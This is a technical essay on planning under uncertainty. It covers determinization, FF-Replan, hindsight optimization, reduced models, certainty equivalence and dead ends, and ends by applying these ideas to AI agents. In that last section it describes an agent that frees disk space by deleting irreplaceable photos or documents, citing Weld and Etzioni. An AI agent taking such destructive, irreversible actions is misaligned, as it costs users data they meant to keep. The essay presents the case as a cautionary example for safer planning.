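These scores don't isolate the effect of ignoring chance. The safe routes in Navigation and TriangleTireworld are also the long ones, so a planner that can't look far enough ahead would fail in much the same way as one that ignores chance. Gimelfarb and colleagues tuned GurobiPlan's lookahead for each instance, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The documentation of pyRDDLGym, the software toolkit they used, warns that GurobiPlan's solving time can grow exponentially and recommends a shorter lookahead.

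The effect of speed is easier to check, because the planners also ran with one and three seconds per step. In Wildfire, GurobiPlan's score rose from 0.29 at one second to 0.55 at three and 0.69 at five. In Navigation, it rose from 0.20 to 0.34 and then only to 0.37, and in CrossingTraffic it didn't improve. Slow solving therefore seems to explain much of GurobiPlan's poor performance in Wildfire and less of it in the other two domains. PROST scored only 0.64 in Wildfire despite using probabilities, while JaxPlan, the third planner in the comparison, scored 0.97.

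Using means also makes this an imperfect test of the criterion, which concerns planners that discard probabilities. A mean of 0.3 retains some information about the risk, although it describes something that can't happen, such as a cell that is 30% on fire. Wildfire illustrates how much this can matter. According to pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Lab AAAI 2024 Part 1* (2024), the chance that a cell with fuel catches fire follows a formula that depends on its burning neighbours. With k of them, the chance is

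1 / (1 + e^(4.5 − k))

A cell's chance of catching fire is about 1% with no burning neighbours, 38% with four and 62% with five. A planner that kept only the most likely outcome would assume that fire never spreads to a cell with fewer than five burning neighbours. Planning with means avoids this assumption, so GurobiPlan's scores may not carry over to FF-Replan.

Planners that use probabilities can also fail. JaxPlan samples random outcomes while it plans, but it scored only 0.16 in TriangleTireworld and 0.45 in CrossingTraffic, below GurobiPlan in both. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest this may be because its samples can miss a chain of unlikely events that leads to a dead end. Larger maps are also difficult. In *ASNets* (2019), four configurations of planners that use probabilities each succeeded in all 30 attempts on the size 4 triangle-tireworld map, but none succeeded more than once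 on the size 10 map.

GurobiPlan also scored zero in some domains for reasons that have little to do with dead ends. One was MountainCar, from the 2023 competition, where a cart has to build up speed in a valley before it can climb a hill. The reward comes only at the top, so a planner whose lookahead is too short to reach it finds no benefit in moving the cart.

A recent robot-control experiment shows that differences in search effort can distort such comparisons. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared planning once with replanning, using neural networks that had learned to predict the results of actions. On Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, replanning raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36%, but it also ran the search six times. A single plan given as much search as replanning could use succeeded in 49% of attempts. On a maze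 task, replanning did better than even a single plan with far more search. The experiment didn't test dead ends, but the Push-T result is a good reason to equalize search in experiments that do.

Other recent work doesn't test the criterion directly. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) and *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) both use triangle-tireworld as a benchmark, but they compare only methods that take chance into account. *POrTAL* includes FF-Replan, which needed more steps than the new planner in every version of a two-floor building with a slow elevator. That building has no dead ends, so the result measures wasted effort, not the probability of reaching the goal.

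### Dead ends that matter

The criterion predicts where replanning will succeed more reliably than where it will fail. In 2004, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded in at least 29 of 30 attempts on each of the 17 problems without dead ends. In 2006, its success rate in domains without dead ends was between 86% and 100%, and slow planning explains most of the shortfall. With dead ends, its success rate ranged from 17% (5 of 30 attempts) to 82%, so the presence of a dead end does little to predict how badly the planner will do.

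The later evidence is also less independent than it looks. Gimelfarb and colleagues write that the 2007 paper influenced the design of later competitions, and that the designers of Navigation and TriangleTireworld meant them to be hard for planners that determinize. Those planners' low scores on these domains confirm that you can build a problem to exploit this weakness, but don't show how often it matters in problems that weren't designed to exploit it.

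Whether replanning fails can vary between instances of the same domain. Suppose a robot in a Navigation problem can cross three risky cells or take a detour through nine safer ones, and a planner that ignores chance picks the shorter route. Each cell on the detour has a 1% chance of making the robot disappear, so the detour succeeds 91% of the time. If the chance is 40% in each risky cell, the short route succeeds only 22% of the time, and the planner loses about 70 percentage points by choosing it. If the chance is 2%, the short route succeeds 94% of the time, so the planner chooses the better route. Both instances count as probabilistically interesting because they have an avoidable dead end, but ignoring chance only hurts the planner in the first.

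The simplest way to tell such instances apart is to run the planner in a simulation of each one. Yoon and colleagues similarly suggested that organizers of future competitions could use a replanner to check that their problems were hard for it.

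## Can ignoring chance be costly when nothing is irreversible?

Under Little and Thiébaux's conditions, a failure counts only if it puts the goal out of reach. But many failures that leave the goal within reach still take a lot of time or other resources to fix. A planner that ignores chance can waste a lot of these resources, even if it reaches the goal every time.

### When repairs are expensive

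Suppose a courier can take two routes to an address. The fast route costs 1 and works nine times in ten. Otherwise, the van breaks down, and a repair costing R returns it to the depot. The safe route costs 3 and always works.

The retry formula, with R as the cost of getting back to the start, gives the expected cost of always taking the fast route:

(1 + 0.1R)/0.9

The two routes cost the same when R is 17. Above that, the safe route is better.

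| Repair cost R | Expected cost, fast route | Cost, safe route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 3 | Fast |
| 17 | 3.00 | 3 | Either |
| 50 | 6.67 | 3 | Safe |
| 500 | 56.67 | 3 | Safe |

A nominal-outcome planner takes the fast route in every row, because it compares 1 with 3 and leaves out the breakdown. After a repair, the van is back in the starting state, so the planner makes the same choice again.

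None of these problems is probabilistically interesting, because both routes reach the address with probability 1. A problem can qualify if it has a one-in-a-million chance of a dead end, but not merely because the planner spends 19 times too much.

The courier corrects the mistake slowly through experience, because the chance of six deliveries in a row without a breakdown is 53%, and each of them costs 2 less than on the safe route. Replanning doesn't help much either. If R is 50 and the courier switches to the safe route after the first breakdown, the expected cost is 1 + 0.1·(50 + 3), or 6.3. Most of the loss comes from the first repair, which happens before the planner reconsiders.

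A planner that gives each outcome a cost of −log p makes the opposite mistake. It always takes the safe route, because that route is certain to go as planned. If a repair costs only 5, the safe route costs nearly twice as much as the fast one.

### Putting a price on a dead end

You can compare a dead end with a repair bill if you can assign the dead end a numerical penalty. Kolobov and colleagues classify problems with dead ends by whether the agent can avoid them entirely and, if not, by whether the penalty for reaching one is finite or infinite.

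Kolobov and colleagues call dead ends avoidable if some policy is certain to reach the goal from the start, such as calling for help in the roof example. This is stricter than Little and Thiébaux's condition, which only requires that some choice make the dead end less likely. If the only options were a wall with a 10% chance of a fatal fall and one with a 40% chance, the dead end would meet Little and Thiébaux's condition, but Kolobov and colleagues would call it unavoidable. Their examples of unavoidable dead ends are missing the concert, which has a finite penalty, and dying on Everest, which has an infinite one.

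Suppose a dead end has a finite price D, and a precaution costing c removes a chance p of ending up there. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p times D, so the precaution pays when

pD > c

On the roof, calling for help takes one more unit of effort than climbing and removes a 40% chance of death. Calling is the better choice if you value your life at more than 2.5 units of effort. In the concert example, suppose missing the concert costs you $300 and the cheap flight has a 30% chance of a missed connection. The expected loss is $90, so a business jet that costs thousands of dollars more isn't worth it.

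The rule leaves out one small saving. An agent that fails partway skips the rest of the task. If this saves V, the precaution is worthwhile when p(D − V) > c. The saving matters only when V is a sizeable part of D.

If the agent incurs a penalty D when it reaches a dead end, it can be better off there than in a state where the goal is still barely possible but the expected cost of trying for it exceeds D. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent accept the penalty and give up at any time. In the concert example, giving up means staying at home. Flying costs the fare plus an expected loss of $90, so it makes sense only if the fare is below $210.

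Adding an action that costs D and ends the task turns every problem with a finite dead-end penalty D into an ordinary problem without dead ends. The agent can then weigh a dead end against other costs.

Minimizing expected cost doesn't always determine how likely the agent is to succeed. Kolobov and colleagues give an example in which one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. If D is 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner may choose either. If D is higher than 4, the planner must choose the action that always reaches the goal.

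They prove that every problem has such a threshold, above which a finite penalty leads to the same policies as an infinite one. On 21 competition problems, a penalty of 500 was high enough, and solving them this way was at least ten times faster than treating the penalty as infinite. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, D, but say that a suitable value is usually easy to guess. Rare failures make guessing harder, because the threshold for a single precaution is about c/p, where c is the cost of the precaution and p is the probability of the failure it prevents. If c is 1 and p is one in a thousand, the threshold is about 1,000, so a penalty of 500 is too low.

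Treating an outcome as infinitely bad justifies every effective precaution against it, however burdensome the precaution and however small the risk. Few real decisions are like this. Even climbing Everest fits poorly, because a climber who stays at home also fails to reach the summit. A planner that maximizes the probability of reaching the summit therefore ranks staying at home below any attempt with some chance of success, however deadly.

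A planner that assigns a separate penalty to each dead end can also distinguish death from being late for dinner. The way down with a 20% chance of killing you is then better than the one with a 30% chance of making you late only if the penalty for death is less than 1.5 times the penalty for being late.

### When planning on the average is exactly right

In some problems, a planner can replace every random quantity with its average and lose nothing. Economists and control engineers call this certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon established it in 1956, and Henri Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, studied it for decisions over several periods. It holds under three conditions:

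- **Linear dynamics:** The next state is a fixed multiple of the current state plus a fixed multiple of the action.
- **Additive noise:** Chance adds a random amount to the next state, and the agent's action doesn't affect that amount.
- **Quadratic cost:** The cost grows with the square of the error, so being off by two costs four times as much as being off by one.

The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) give a short proof for a single decision. Suppose you choose a number a, chance then produces a number W with average m, and you pay (a − W)². Your expected cost is

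(a − m)² + variance of W

The variance is the same whatever you choose, so the best choice is the available number closest to m, just as it would be if you knew that W would equal m.

The argument extends to many steps. When the costs are quadratic, a disturbance adds two terms to the future cost. One is proportional to the disturbance and averages to zero, and the other depends only on the disturbance, so no action can change it. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) explains that the best way to control the system is therefore the same for every noise distribution with an average of zero.

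QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, checks this numerically. In its example, 90% of any deviation from the target carries over to the next step, and the agent can push against it. The best push is about 0.52 times the current deviation, whether there is no noise or a great deal. Noise still increases the agent's loss, and doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples the loss it adds.

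The agent still has to respond to each disturbance as it happens. This is nominal-outcome planning, and here no other method can do better.

However, the nominal outcome must be the average, which isn't always the most likely one. Suppose a tow truck serves a long, straight road. On 99 days out of 100, the breakdown is 1 km west of the garage, and on the remaining day it is 99 km east, so the average location is the garage. If the truck can wait either 1 km west or 0.9 km east of the garage, a planner that uses the average chooses the eastern spot because it is closer to the garage.

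If the cost is the square of the distance, the eastern spot is only slightly better, with an expected cost of 99.8 compared with 100 for the western spot. If the cost is simply the distance, the truck drives 2.86 km on average from the eastern spot and only 1 km from the western one. A planner that used the most likely location would have correctly chosen the western spot. The example is adapted from *Certainty equivalence*, which also proves that when the cost is a distance, the cost of planning on the average is at most three times the minimum.

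Certainty equivalence can also fail when chance affects how strongly an action works. William Brainard showed in 1967 that the agent should then usually act more cautiously, as *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) recounts in its history of central bank policy. Suppose a room is 10 degrees too cold, and each unit of heating warms it by one degree on average, with a standard deviation of half a degree. The expected squared error is 25 with ten units of heating but 20 with eight. Using less heat leaves the room too cold on average but makes its temperature vary less.

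*Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes problems with linear costs in which planning on the average is still optimal even though chance affects the strength of actions. For systems that don't meet such special conditions, *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the loss, provided that the costs and dynamics are suitably smooth. These results don't apply well to a van that either arrives or needs a repair costing 50, because a small change in luck causes a large jump in cost.

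### Measuring what it costs to ignore chance

In *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs with fixed recourse*, John Birge (1982) studied a direct measure of the loss from ignoring chance. This measure, the value of the stochastic solution, is the difference in expected cost or profit between a plan based on averages and the best plan that takes chance into account.

*Pop-up shop*, an example from the optimization software company AMPL, describes a shop that must order its stock before it knows the weather. The shop earns 28 on each item it sells and loses 10 on each item left over. Demand is 650 with probability 0.1, 400 with probability 0.6 and 200 with probability 0.3, for an average of 365.

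1. If the shop orders 365 items and demand is exactly average, its profit is 10,220.
2. Demand is never exactly average. Over the three possible levels of demand, an order of 365 earns 8,339 on average.
3. The best order is 400 items, which earns 8,920 on average.

The value of the stochastic solution is 8,920 − 8,339, or 581. The 10,220 is not part of this calculation because no order can earn that much on average.

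A standard textbook example shows how small the loss from ignoring chance can be. In Jørn Vatn's version, *The Farmers Problem* (2024), a farmer has 500 acres for wheat, corn and sugar beets. Beets sell for $36 a ton up to 6,000 tons and $10 a ton beyond that. Yields are equally likely to be normal, 20% higher or 20% lower. A farmer who plans for a normal year plants 300 acres of beets, which yield exactly 6,000 tons in such a year. In a good year, the farmer has to sell another 1,200 tons at the low price. The best plan is to plant only 250 acres of beets, which yield 6,000 tons only in a good year.

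| Weather | Profit, plan for a normal year | Profit, best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $148,000 | $167,000 |
| Normal | $118,600 | $109,350 |
| Bad | $55,120 | $48,820 |
| Average | $107,240 | $108,390 |

The value of the stochastic solution is $1,150, about 1% of the profit. Assuming that every year is normal overestimates the resulting plan's average profit by more than $11,000, yet that plan is almost as good as the best one. It also earns more than the best plan in two years out of three, so a farmer who compared the two over a few seasons could easily prefer the wrong one.

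This loss is separate from the cost of not knowing the future. If the farmer knew the weather before planting, the average profit would be about $7,000 higher than under the best plan. Better planning can't recover that money, but a better forecast might recover some of it.

The loss was also small in a larger application. *A Two Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Port Infrastructure Planning* (2022) compares a plan based on average demand, which costs $1,246 million a year, with one that accounts for several levels of demand, which costs $1,225 million. The difference is less than 2%.

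The farmer loses little because many decisions can wait until after the harvest, when the farmer can buy missing feed or sell any surplus. The courier can't adjust like this once the van has broken down. You can measure the courier's loss the same way, using the nominal outcome instead of the average. If a repair costs 50, the loss is 6.67 − 3, or 3.67, which is more than the cost of the safe route. If a repair costs less than 17, the loss is zero.

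To calculate the exact loss from ignoring chance, you normally have to solve the full problem, which planning for one outcome was meant to avoid. Birge showed how to bound the loss by solving smaller problems. You can also compare the nominal plan with any cautious alternative. If the alternative has a lower expected cost, the loss is at least the difference.

### How deadlines and budgets create dead ends

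Even a harmless failure uses up time or money. If either is limited, failing at an action the agent could otherwise retry may lead to a dead end. Steinmetz and colleagues represent this by including the remaining budget in the state and counting any state with a negative budget as lost. A limit on the number of steps works the same way.

Suppose that a repair costs the courier 50. The right choice then depends on the budget:

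- **At least 54:** The courier can afford the fast route, a repair and then the safe route. Both routes can therefore lead to certain delivery, though starting with the fast one costs more on average.
- **At least 3 but less than 54:** The safe route always works. If the courier takes the fast route and the van breaks down, the remaining budget is too small to guarantee delivery, so the problem is now probabilistically interesting.
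- **At least 1 but less than 3:** The courier can't afford the safe route. The fast route is the only option and works 90% of the time.

A budget can also run out through a series of losses that are each affordable, which is how a gambler goes broke.

Time pressure can make a risky action the right one. *Online Planning in MDPs with Stochastic Durative Actions* (Berman, Brafman and Karpas, 2025) describes a choice between two actions. One is quick and likely to work but leads to a dead end if it fails. The other is slower and less likely to work, but the agent can try it again. Without a deadline, the agent should normally keep trying the slower action, but if there isn't enough time for that, the risky action is better.

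For example, suppose the risky action takes 5 minutes and works 80% of the time, while the repeatable one takes 10 minutes and works 40% of the time. With 10 minutes left, the agent has time for only one attempt, so it should choose the risky action. With an hour left, it could try the repeatable action up to six times, for a 95% chance of success. Trying it up to five times and saving the risky action for the last 10 minutes raises the chance to 98%.

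A nominal-outcome planner that minimizes time takes the risky action immediately, because it expects that action to take 5 minutes and the alternative to take 10. It succeeds 80% of the time, even when it has an hour. A planner that never takes the risky action succeeds only 40% of the time when it has 10 minutes. To choose correctly, a planner needs both the probabilities and the time remaining.

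Berman and colleagues tested their planner on problems with tight deadlines, which allowed enough time for the best plan plus one failed action. In one problem, an agent had to free a car from mud by pushing it, pressing the accelerator or looking for a rock to put under a wheel. With one second to plan before each decision, the better of the planner's two versions succeeded in 91 of 100 attempts. Success rates across their tests rose when they relaxed the deadlines. All the planners they compared took chance into account, so the results don't show how much worse a nominal-outcome planner would have done.

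Missing a deadline often has a finite cost. Suppose a breakdown costs the courier only a refund to the customer for late delivery. The safe route costs 2 more than the fast one and removes a 10% chance of paying the refund, so it is worth taking only if the refund is more than 20.

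## How much of the uncertainty must a planner keep?

To choose between two routes, the courier needed to consider only the chance of a breakdown and the cost of a repair. A planner can likewise keep some of the uncertainty in a problem and discard the rest. Researchers have tried several methods, which differ in which uncertainty they keep and how much computation they need.

### Sampling possible futures

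In 2008, the team behind FF-Replan, together with Subbarao Kambhampati, presented FF-Hindsight, a planner that runs FF many times before each action. Its method is called hindsight optimization. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, describe how it works:

1. The program samples a number of possible futures. Each one fixes in advance what every action would do at every time step, with outcomes drawn according to their real probabilities.
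2. For each action available now, the program lists the states that the action could lead to.
3. From each of those states, FF looks for a plan in each sampled future, as if that future were certain.
4. The program averages the costs of these plans, weights each state by its probability, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

On the roof, this planner calls for help, because climbing kills you 40% of the time and no plan works after that. Because it counts the futures in which either lift arrives, it also chooses correctly between the drainpipe and the two lifts, unlike a planner with −log p costs.

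The program needs more computation than FF-Replan. With ten available actions, two possible results for each and 20 sampled futures, it calls FF 400 times before it acts, while FF-Replan calls FF at most once.

### The error of knowing the future

Hindsight optimization can still be too optimistic. Let C(s, F, π) be the cost of following policy π from state s in future F, and let E be the average over futures. The best expected cost is

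V(s) = min over π of E[C(s, F, π)]

but hindsight optimization estimates

H(s) = E[min over π of C(s, F, π)]

The first formula requires a single policy for all futures, while the second allows a separate plan for each future, made with full knowledge of what will happen. H(s) can therefore be lower than V(s) but never higher.

Suppose an old lift gets you off the roof safely 90% of the time and otherwise falls. You could instead jump to the next roof, which has four drainpipes. Each has an independent 50% chance of holding, and you can't tell which are sound. At least one holds in 94% of futures, and in those futures FF always picks a sound one because it plans with the future already fixed. The planner therefore rates the jump above the lift and chooses it. Once on the next roof, it correctly gives each drainpipe a 50% chance, but it can't go back to the lift.

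FF-Hindsight might avoid this problem, because it draws one random number per time step and uses it for every action. If the program describes the drainpipes identically, they all hold or all break in a given step. But if you can wait on the roof, FF can still plan to climb in a step when they will hold.

Yoon and colleagues' improved planner, FF-Hindsight+, first finds plans for the sampled futures from the current state. To save time, it then evaluates only the actions that begin one of those plans. In Boxworld, this ruled out more than 80% of the available actions.

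Yoon and colleagues illustrate a weakness of the shortcut with a safe action that always leads to the goal but takes one step longer than several risky ones. Each risky action works half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. In almost every future, some risky action works, so FF's short plan starts with that one. With ten independent risky actions and 20 futures, the safe action has about a 2% chance of being considered.

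### Results on Little and Thiébaux's problems

Yoon and colleagues tested both planners on problems from the 2007 paper, including the roof. The table shows how many of 30 attempts reached the goal.

| Problem | FF-Replan | FF-Hindsight | FF-Hindsight+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 19 | 30 | 30 |
| River crossing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Triangle-tireworld, map 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Triangle-tireworld, map 10 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
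| Triangle-tireworld, map 17 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

FF-Replan's 19 successes on the roof are about what you would expect from always climbing. Its failures in triangle-tireworld are more surprising, because the single-outcome version used here succeeded every time in Pineda and Zilberstein's tests. It succeeded there thanks to a lucky tie-break, which presumably went the other way here.

FF-Hindsight+ solved the larger maps with the same number of sampled futures, so FF-Hindsight seems to have failed on them mostly because it was too slow.

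Most of FF-Replan's failures on the exploding blocks problem from the 2004 competition were avoidable. Both hindsight planners succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, against 3 for FF-Replan in the same test. The competition results alone could not show this, because no competitor did better than FF-Replan and the problem might just have been hard. On the tire problem with dead ends, the hindsight planners succeeded 18 times, more than FF-Replan's 7 but well short of one competitor, which succeeded all 30 times.

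Considering more of the uncertainty also made some results worse. Over all 20 problems from 2004, FF-Hindsight reached the goal in 365 of 600 attempts and FF-Replan in 414. On one Blocksworld problem, FF-Replan finished all 30 attempts in about a minute, while FF-Hindsight finished 8 in half an hour. Blocksworld has no dead ends, so the extra calculation didn't help enough to make up for the time it took.

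Sampling can also miss a rare outcome that the goal depends on. FF-Hindsight never reached the goal in the air travel problems because its samples didn't include the unlikely success of the final action. FF-Hindsight+ adds one plan from all-outcomes determinization to the sampled ones, and it reached the goal in 310 of 450 attempts on the 2006 versions of these problems.

FF-Hindsight+ also reuses a plan as long as all the relevant futures agree on the next action. Yoon and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to carry ten balls to another room. They varied how many of the balls were slippery, and picking up a slippery ball failed half the time. FF-Hindsight took 14 minutes for 30 attempts however many balls were slippery. FF-Hindsight+ took longer when more balls were slippery, from less than a minute with none to 3 minutes with half and 6 minutes with all.

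### Preparing for likely surprises

RFF, which Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch, Ugur Kuter and Guillaume Infantes developed, won the 2008 competition. It starts with a plan from FF and simulates that plan using the real probabilities. Where the simulations reach states the plan doesn't cover, RFF calls FF again and adds the new plans to its policy. It repeats this until the simulated chance of leaving the policy falls below a threshold. If the agent leaves the policy during execution, it has to replan.

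In a problem without dead ends, the threshold controls how often the agent has to stop and replan. This may matter even when replanning takes little computation, because a robot shouldn't stop halfway across a road.

In domains with dead ends, the threshold limits the risk of failure only indirectly. If RFF gets the chance of leaving the policy below 20%, the agent should reach the goal at least 80% of the time, apart from sampling error. But a policy with a 15% chance of death meets this threshold, as does one with a 15% chance of a harmless detour, and RFF doesn't search for a safer policy once it has one that meets the threshold.

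RFF also may be unable to meet the threshold by adding plans. Suppose a car's route passes through two places without spare tires, and each move has a 50% chance of causing a flat. The car gets stuck 75% of the time, and since no plan exists for a stranded car, only a different route would help.

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, tested RFF with a threshold of 20%, using the most likely outcomes to make its plans. On exploding blocks, it succeeded in 187 of 500 attempts, the same number as single-outcome FF-Replan. In triangle-tireworld, it ran out of time on the three largest of ten maps. In the air travel problems, it failed almost every time because the nominal outcomes it planned with made the goal unreachable, and preparing for surprises didn't make up for that.

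### Planning for a limited number of surprises

Pineda and Zilberstein's method divides each action's outcomes into primary outcomes, which can occur any number of times in a plan, and exceptions, which can occur at most k times. The resulting problem is called a reduced model. With one primary outcome per action and k = 0, it is the same as single-outcome determinization.

Until k exceptions have occurred, the planner uses the real probabilities. After that, it assumes that only primary outcomes can occur. If k exceptions occur during execution, the agent makes a new plan that allows for k more.

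Planning for at most k failures greatly reduces the number of cases when k is small. If a plan has 20 actions and each can succeed or fail, there are more than a million combinations of successes and failures. Only 21 of them have at most one failure, and 1,351 have at most three.

Pineda and Zilberstein measured the effect on a simulated racetrack, where the car must reach the finish in as few moves as possible. When the driver accelerates or brakes, the car has a 10% chance of slipping and keeping its speed, and smaller errors are also possible. The track had 34,897 states and three alternative finishes. The table compares planners that kept one primary outcome per action with a planner that used the full model.

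| Exceptions allowed (k) | Extra moves, on average | Planning time, as a share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19–35% | about 0.01% |
| 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–1.8% |
| 2 | 1–1.5% | 7–25% |
| 3 | less than 1% | 48–119% |

Allowing for one exception removed most of the loss and took less than 2% of the time needed to plan with the full model. Allowing for three exceptions gained little more, and for one of the finishes it took longer than using the full model. When the planners had at most 0.2 seconds per action, the one that allowed for a single exception did best. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per action to do about as well.

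These results concern wasted moves. If there are dead ends, k may need to be larger, because it can take several surprises to reach one. Suppose a driver carries one spare tire. One flat is harmless, but a second leaves the car stranded. A planner with k = 1 considers only one flat, so it treats a long road without a garage as safe. After the first flat, it plans again and takes a second into account, but by then the car may be far from help.

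On exploding blocks, the planner's success rate did rise with k, from 214 of 500 attempts with one exception to 252 with three. For each domain, Pineda and Zilberstein reported results for the best k from zero to three, so the comparison with other planners somewhat favours their method.

### Choosing which outcomes to keep

Which outcomes the planner keeps matters more than how many. Pineda and Zilberstein calculated the best possible choice of primary outcomes on three other racetracks. On the largest track, planning with the best single-outcome model cost 49% more than the optimal policy, and allowing up to two outcomes reduced the difference to 12%. All-outcomes determinization discards no outcome, but it cost about twice as much as the optimal policy on every track. It lets the planner pick which outcome will occur. Because choosing not to accelerate has a small chance of pushing the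 car in any direction, the planner may plan to reach the finish without ever choosing to accelerate.

Adding an outcome can make the plan worse. In the experiment with three finishes, adding a second primary outcome reduced the number of moves for two finishes but slightly increased it for the third.

Since no simple rule identifies the right outcomes to keep, Pineda and Zilberstein had a program learn them. It takes the smallest instance of a domain, tries every way of keeping one outcome per action, and simulates the resulting planner on the real problem. It then selects the option with the highest success rate, breaking ties by cost. This took about two minutes at most, including solving the small instance.

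In triangle-tireworld, the program learned to assume that every move causes a flat tire, which leads to the safe route on a map of any size. With this assumption, it had a 100% success rate on all ten maps, regardless of how it broke ties. The planner was essentially FF-Replan, so the whole improvement over the all-outcomes version came from the choice of outcome.

In the air travel problems, the program learned the opposite. It treated five actions that are unlikely to succeed as certain to succeed, including one that works only 1 time in 25. After a failure in these problems, the planner only has to retry the action, and it again succeeded every time.

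The method did badly on exploding blocks. The program learned to assume that blocks explode when the robot puts them on the table but not when it puts them on other blocks. With k = 0, the planner succeeded at all on only 3 of the 10 problems and did worse than ordinary FF-Replan. An approach that works on the smallest instance may therefore fail on larger ones, and a planner may need some real probabilities as well as a good choice of outcomes.

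### When one outcome is enough

A problem can be probabilistically interesting because of a single outcome of a single action, such as the fall in the roof example or the flat tire in triangle-tireworld. A planner that takes this outcome into account can assume that everything else will go as intended. So a planner doesn't necessarily have to model all the uncertainty in a problem that meets Little and Thiébaux's conditions.

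Sometimes the planner doesn't need an outcome's probability. Triangle-tireworld has a completely safe route, so the planner only needs to account for the possibility of a flat tire. But if it must climb one of two walls, one with a 10% chance of a fatal fall and the other with a 40% chance, it needs those probabilities to choose between them, because assuming a fall on both would leave it without a plan.

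A planner can find the important outcomes by checking, for each outcome its plan ignores, whether the goal would still be reachable. For a plan with 20 actions and one ignored outcome each, this takes 20 more calls to a classical planner. If one of those calls finds no way to the goal, the planner should include that outcome and plan again. This check misses dead ends that occur only after two ignored outcomes, such as a second flat tire. It also misses outcomes that are expensive to recover from, unless the planner compares costs as well.

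Language-model agents can make a similar check without a formal model. In Tang and colleagues' test, the agent acted safely far more often when a model reviewed its proposed actions, even though the review covered only the next step.

A planner can also treat chance differently in different parts of a problem. *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy, 2018) proposed using several rules for selecting outcomes instead of applying one rule to every action in every state. This lets a planner keep more detail where a mistake would have serious consequences and less where it can try again.

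*POrTAL* uses selective lookahead to plan for robots that don't know where objects are. The planner samples one possible arrangement of the objects, gets a complete plan for it from a classical planner, and adds that plan to a tree of possible futures. It then marks the points where the robot might see something that contradicts the plan, such as an empty desk, and concentrates further planning on those points.

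The tests compared POrTAL with POMCP, which builds its tree one action at a time and needs many simulations to find a promising direction. When some locations were much more likely than others, POrTAL needed fewer steps with 4 seconds of planning per action than POMCP did with 16, even though POMCP received extra rewards for making progress. POMCP sometimes did better when there were many equally likely locations. POrTAL improved little beyond 10 to 20 seconds of planning per action.

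In these tests, the robot's actions always worked, and only the locations of objects and people were uncertain. POrTAL's developers expect it to perform poorly in some domains where the robot must prepare for surprises to avoid dead ends.

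## How can the test be applied to an AI agent's working environment?

The competition problems came with a complete list of states, actions and probabilities, but a laptop, a company database or an inbox doesn't. To test whether one of these is probabilistically interesting, you have to write the description yourself. It can be rough, because a planner can ignore many outcomes without losing much. It mainly needs to include the outcomes that put the goal out of reach or take a lot of work to repair.

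### The procedure

Suppose you ask an agent to free up 50 GB on your laptop. It finds a 60 GB folder called "Photos copy", which it can delete in a moment. It could also free the space by sorting through old downloads, which would take 20 minutes. You can apply Little and Thiébaux's conditions in five steps:

1. Write down the goal, including anything that must survive. Here, the goal is 50 GB of free space with no photos lost. Only the user can supply this in full, so the evidence is the user's answers and standing instructions.
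2. List the possible outcomes of each action. Deleting the folder may remove a spare copy of the photos or the only copy. Documentation usually covers the intended outcome. For the others, you need error logs, reports of past incidents, and trial runs in a copy of the environment.
3. Find the dead ends by asking, for each outcome, whether the goal is still within reach. If the folder holds the only copy and you have no backup, deleting it leads to a dead end. A backup counts as evidence against a dead end if somebody has restored files from it.
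4. Look for a safer action that still reaches the goal, such as sorting through the downloads. You need to know that the action works and that the agent has the tools and permissions for it.
5. Compare costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the folder holds the only copy, and losing it would be as bad for you as 500 minutes of extra work. The expected loss is 50 minutes and the safer action takes 20, so the safer action is better. Your estimates can be rough, because this answer changes only if the chance is below 4%.

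If you find a dead end and a safer action, the task is probabilistically interesting. Comparing costs shows how much this matters and also reveals mistakes that the agent could repair only with great difficulty. If there is no safer action, better planning can't help, and you have to decide whether the task is worth the risk.

### What the user wants kept

If you had written the goal as only "50 GB of free space", deleting the photos would reach it in one action, whether or not they were the only copy. The problem would have no dead end, and even a planner that knew the probabilities perfectly would delete them too.

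Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, described a very similar case. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. They proposed two kinds of constraint to add to the user's request:

- A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a condition false if it was true at the start. In their example, every file must either still exist or be on a backup tape. This constraint overrides the user's request, so the agent must refuse if it can't find a way to respect it.
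- A "restore" constraint only has to hold when the agent finishes. The agent may decompress a file to search it, for example, but has to compress it again afterwards. If the constraint conflicts with the request, the request wins.

Before adding an action that would break a dont-disturb constraint, Weld and Etzioni's planner looks for an extra step that prevents the violation, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. With restore constraints, it plans for the main goal first and the cleanup afterwards. If two actions both reach the goal but one leaves a mess that nothing can clean up, the planner may already have chosen that one when it starts planning the cleanup. It then can't achieve everything the user wanted, which makes this an avoidable dead end even though nothing in the problem is random.

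You can also ask the agent to preserve too much. Weld and Etzioni point out that some changes can't be undone and that achieving some goals uses up resources, as making an omelette uses up eggs. If the goal forbade every permanent change, the agent could do almost nothing. A practical rule is to list the things the user would pay to get back, with a rough price for each.

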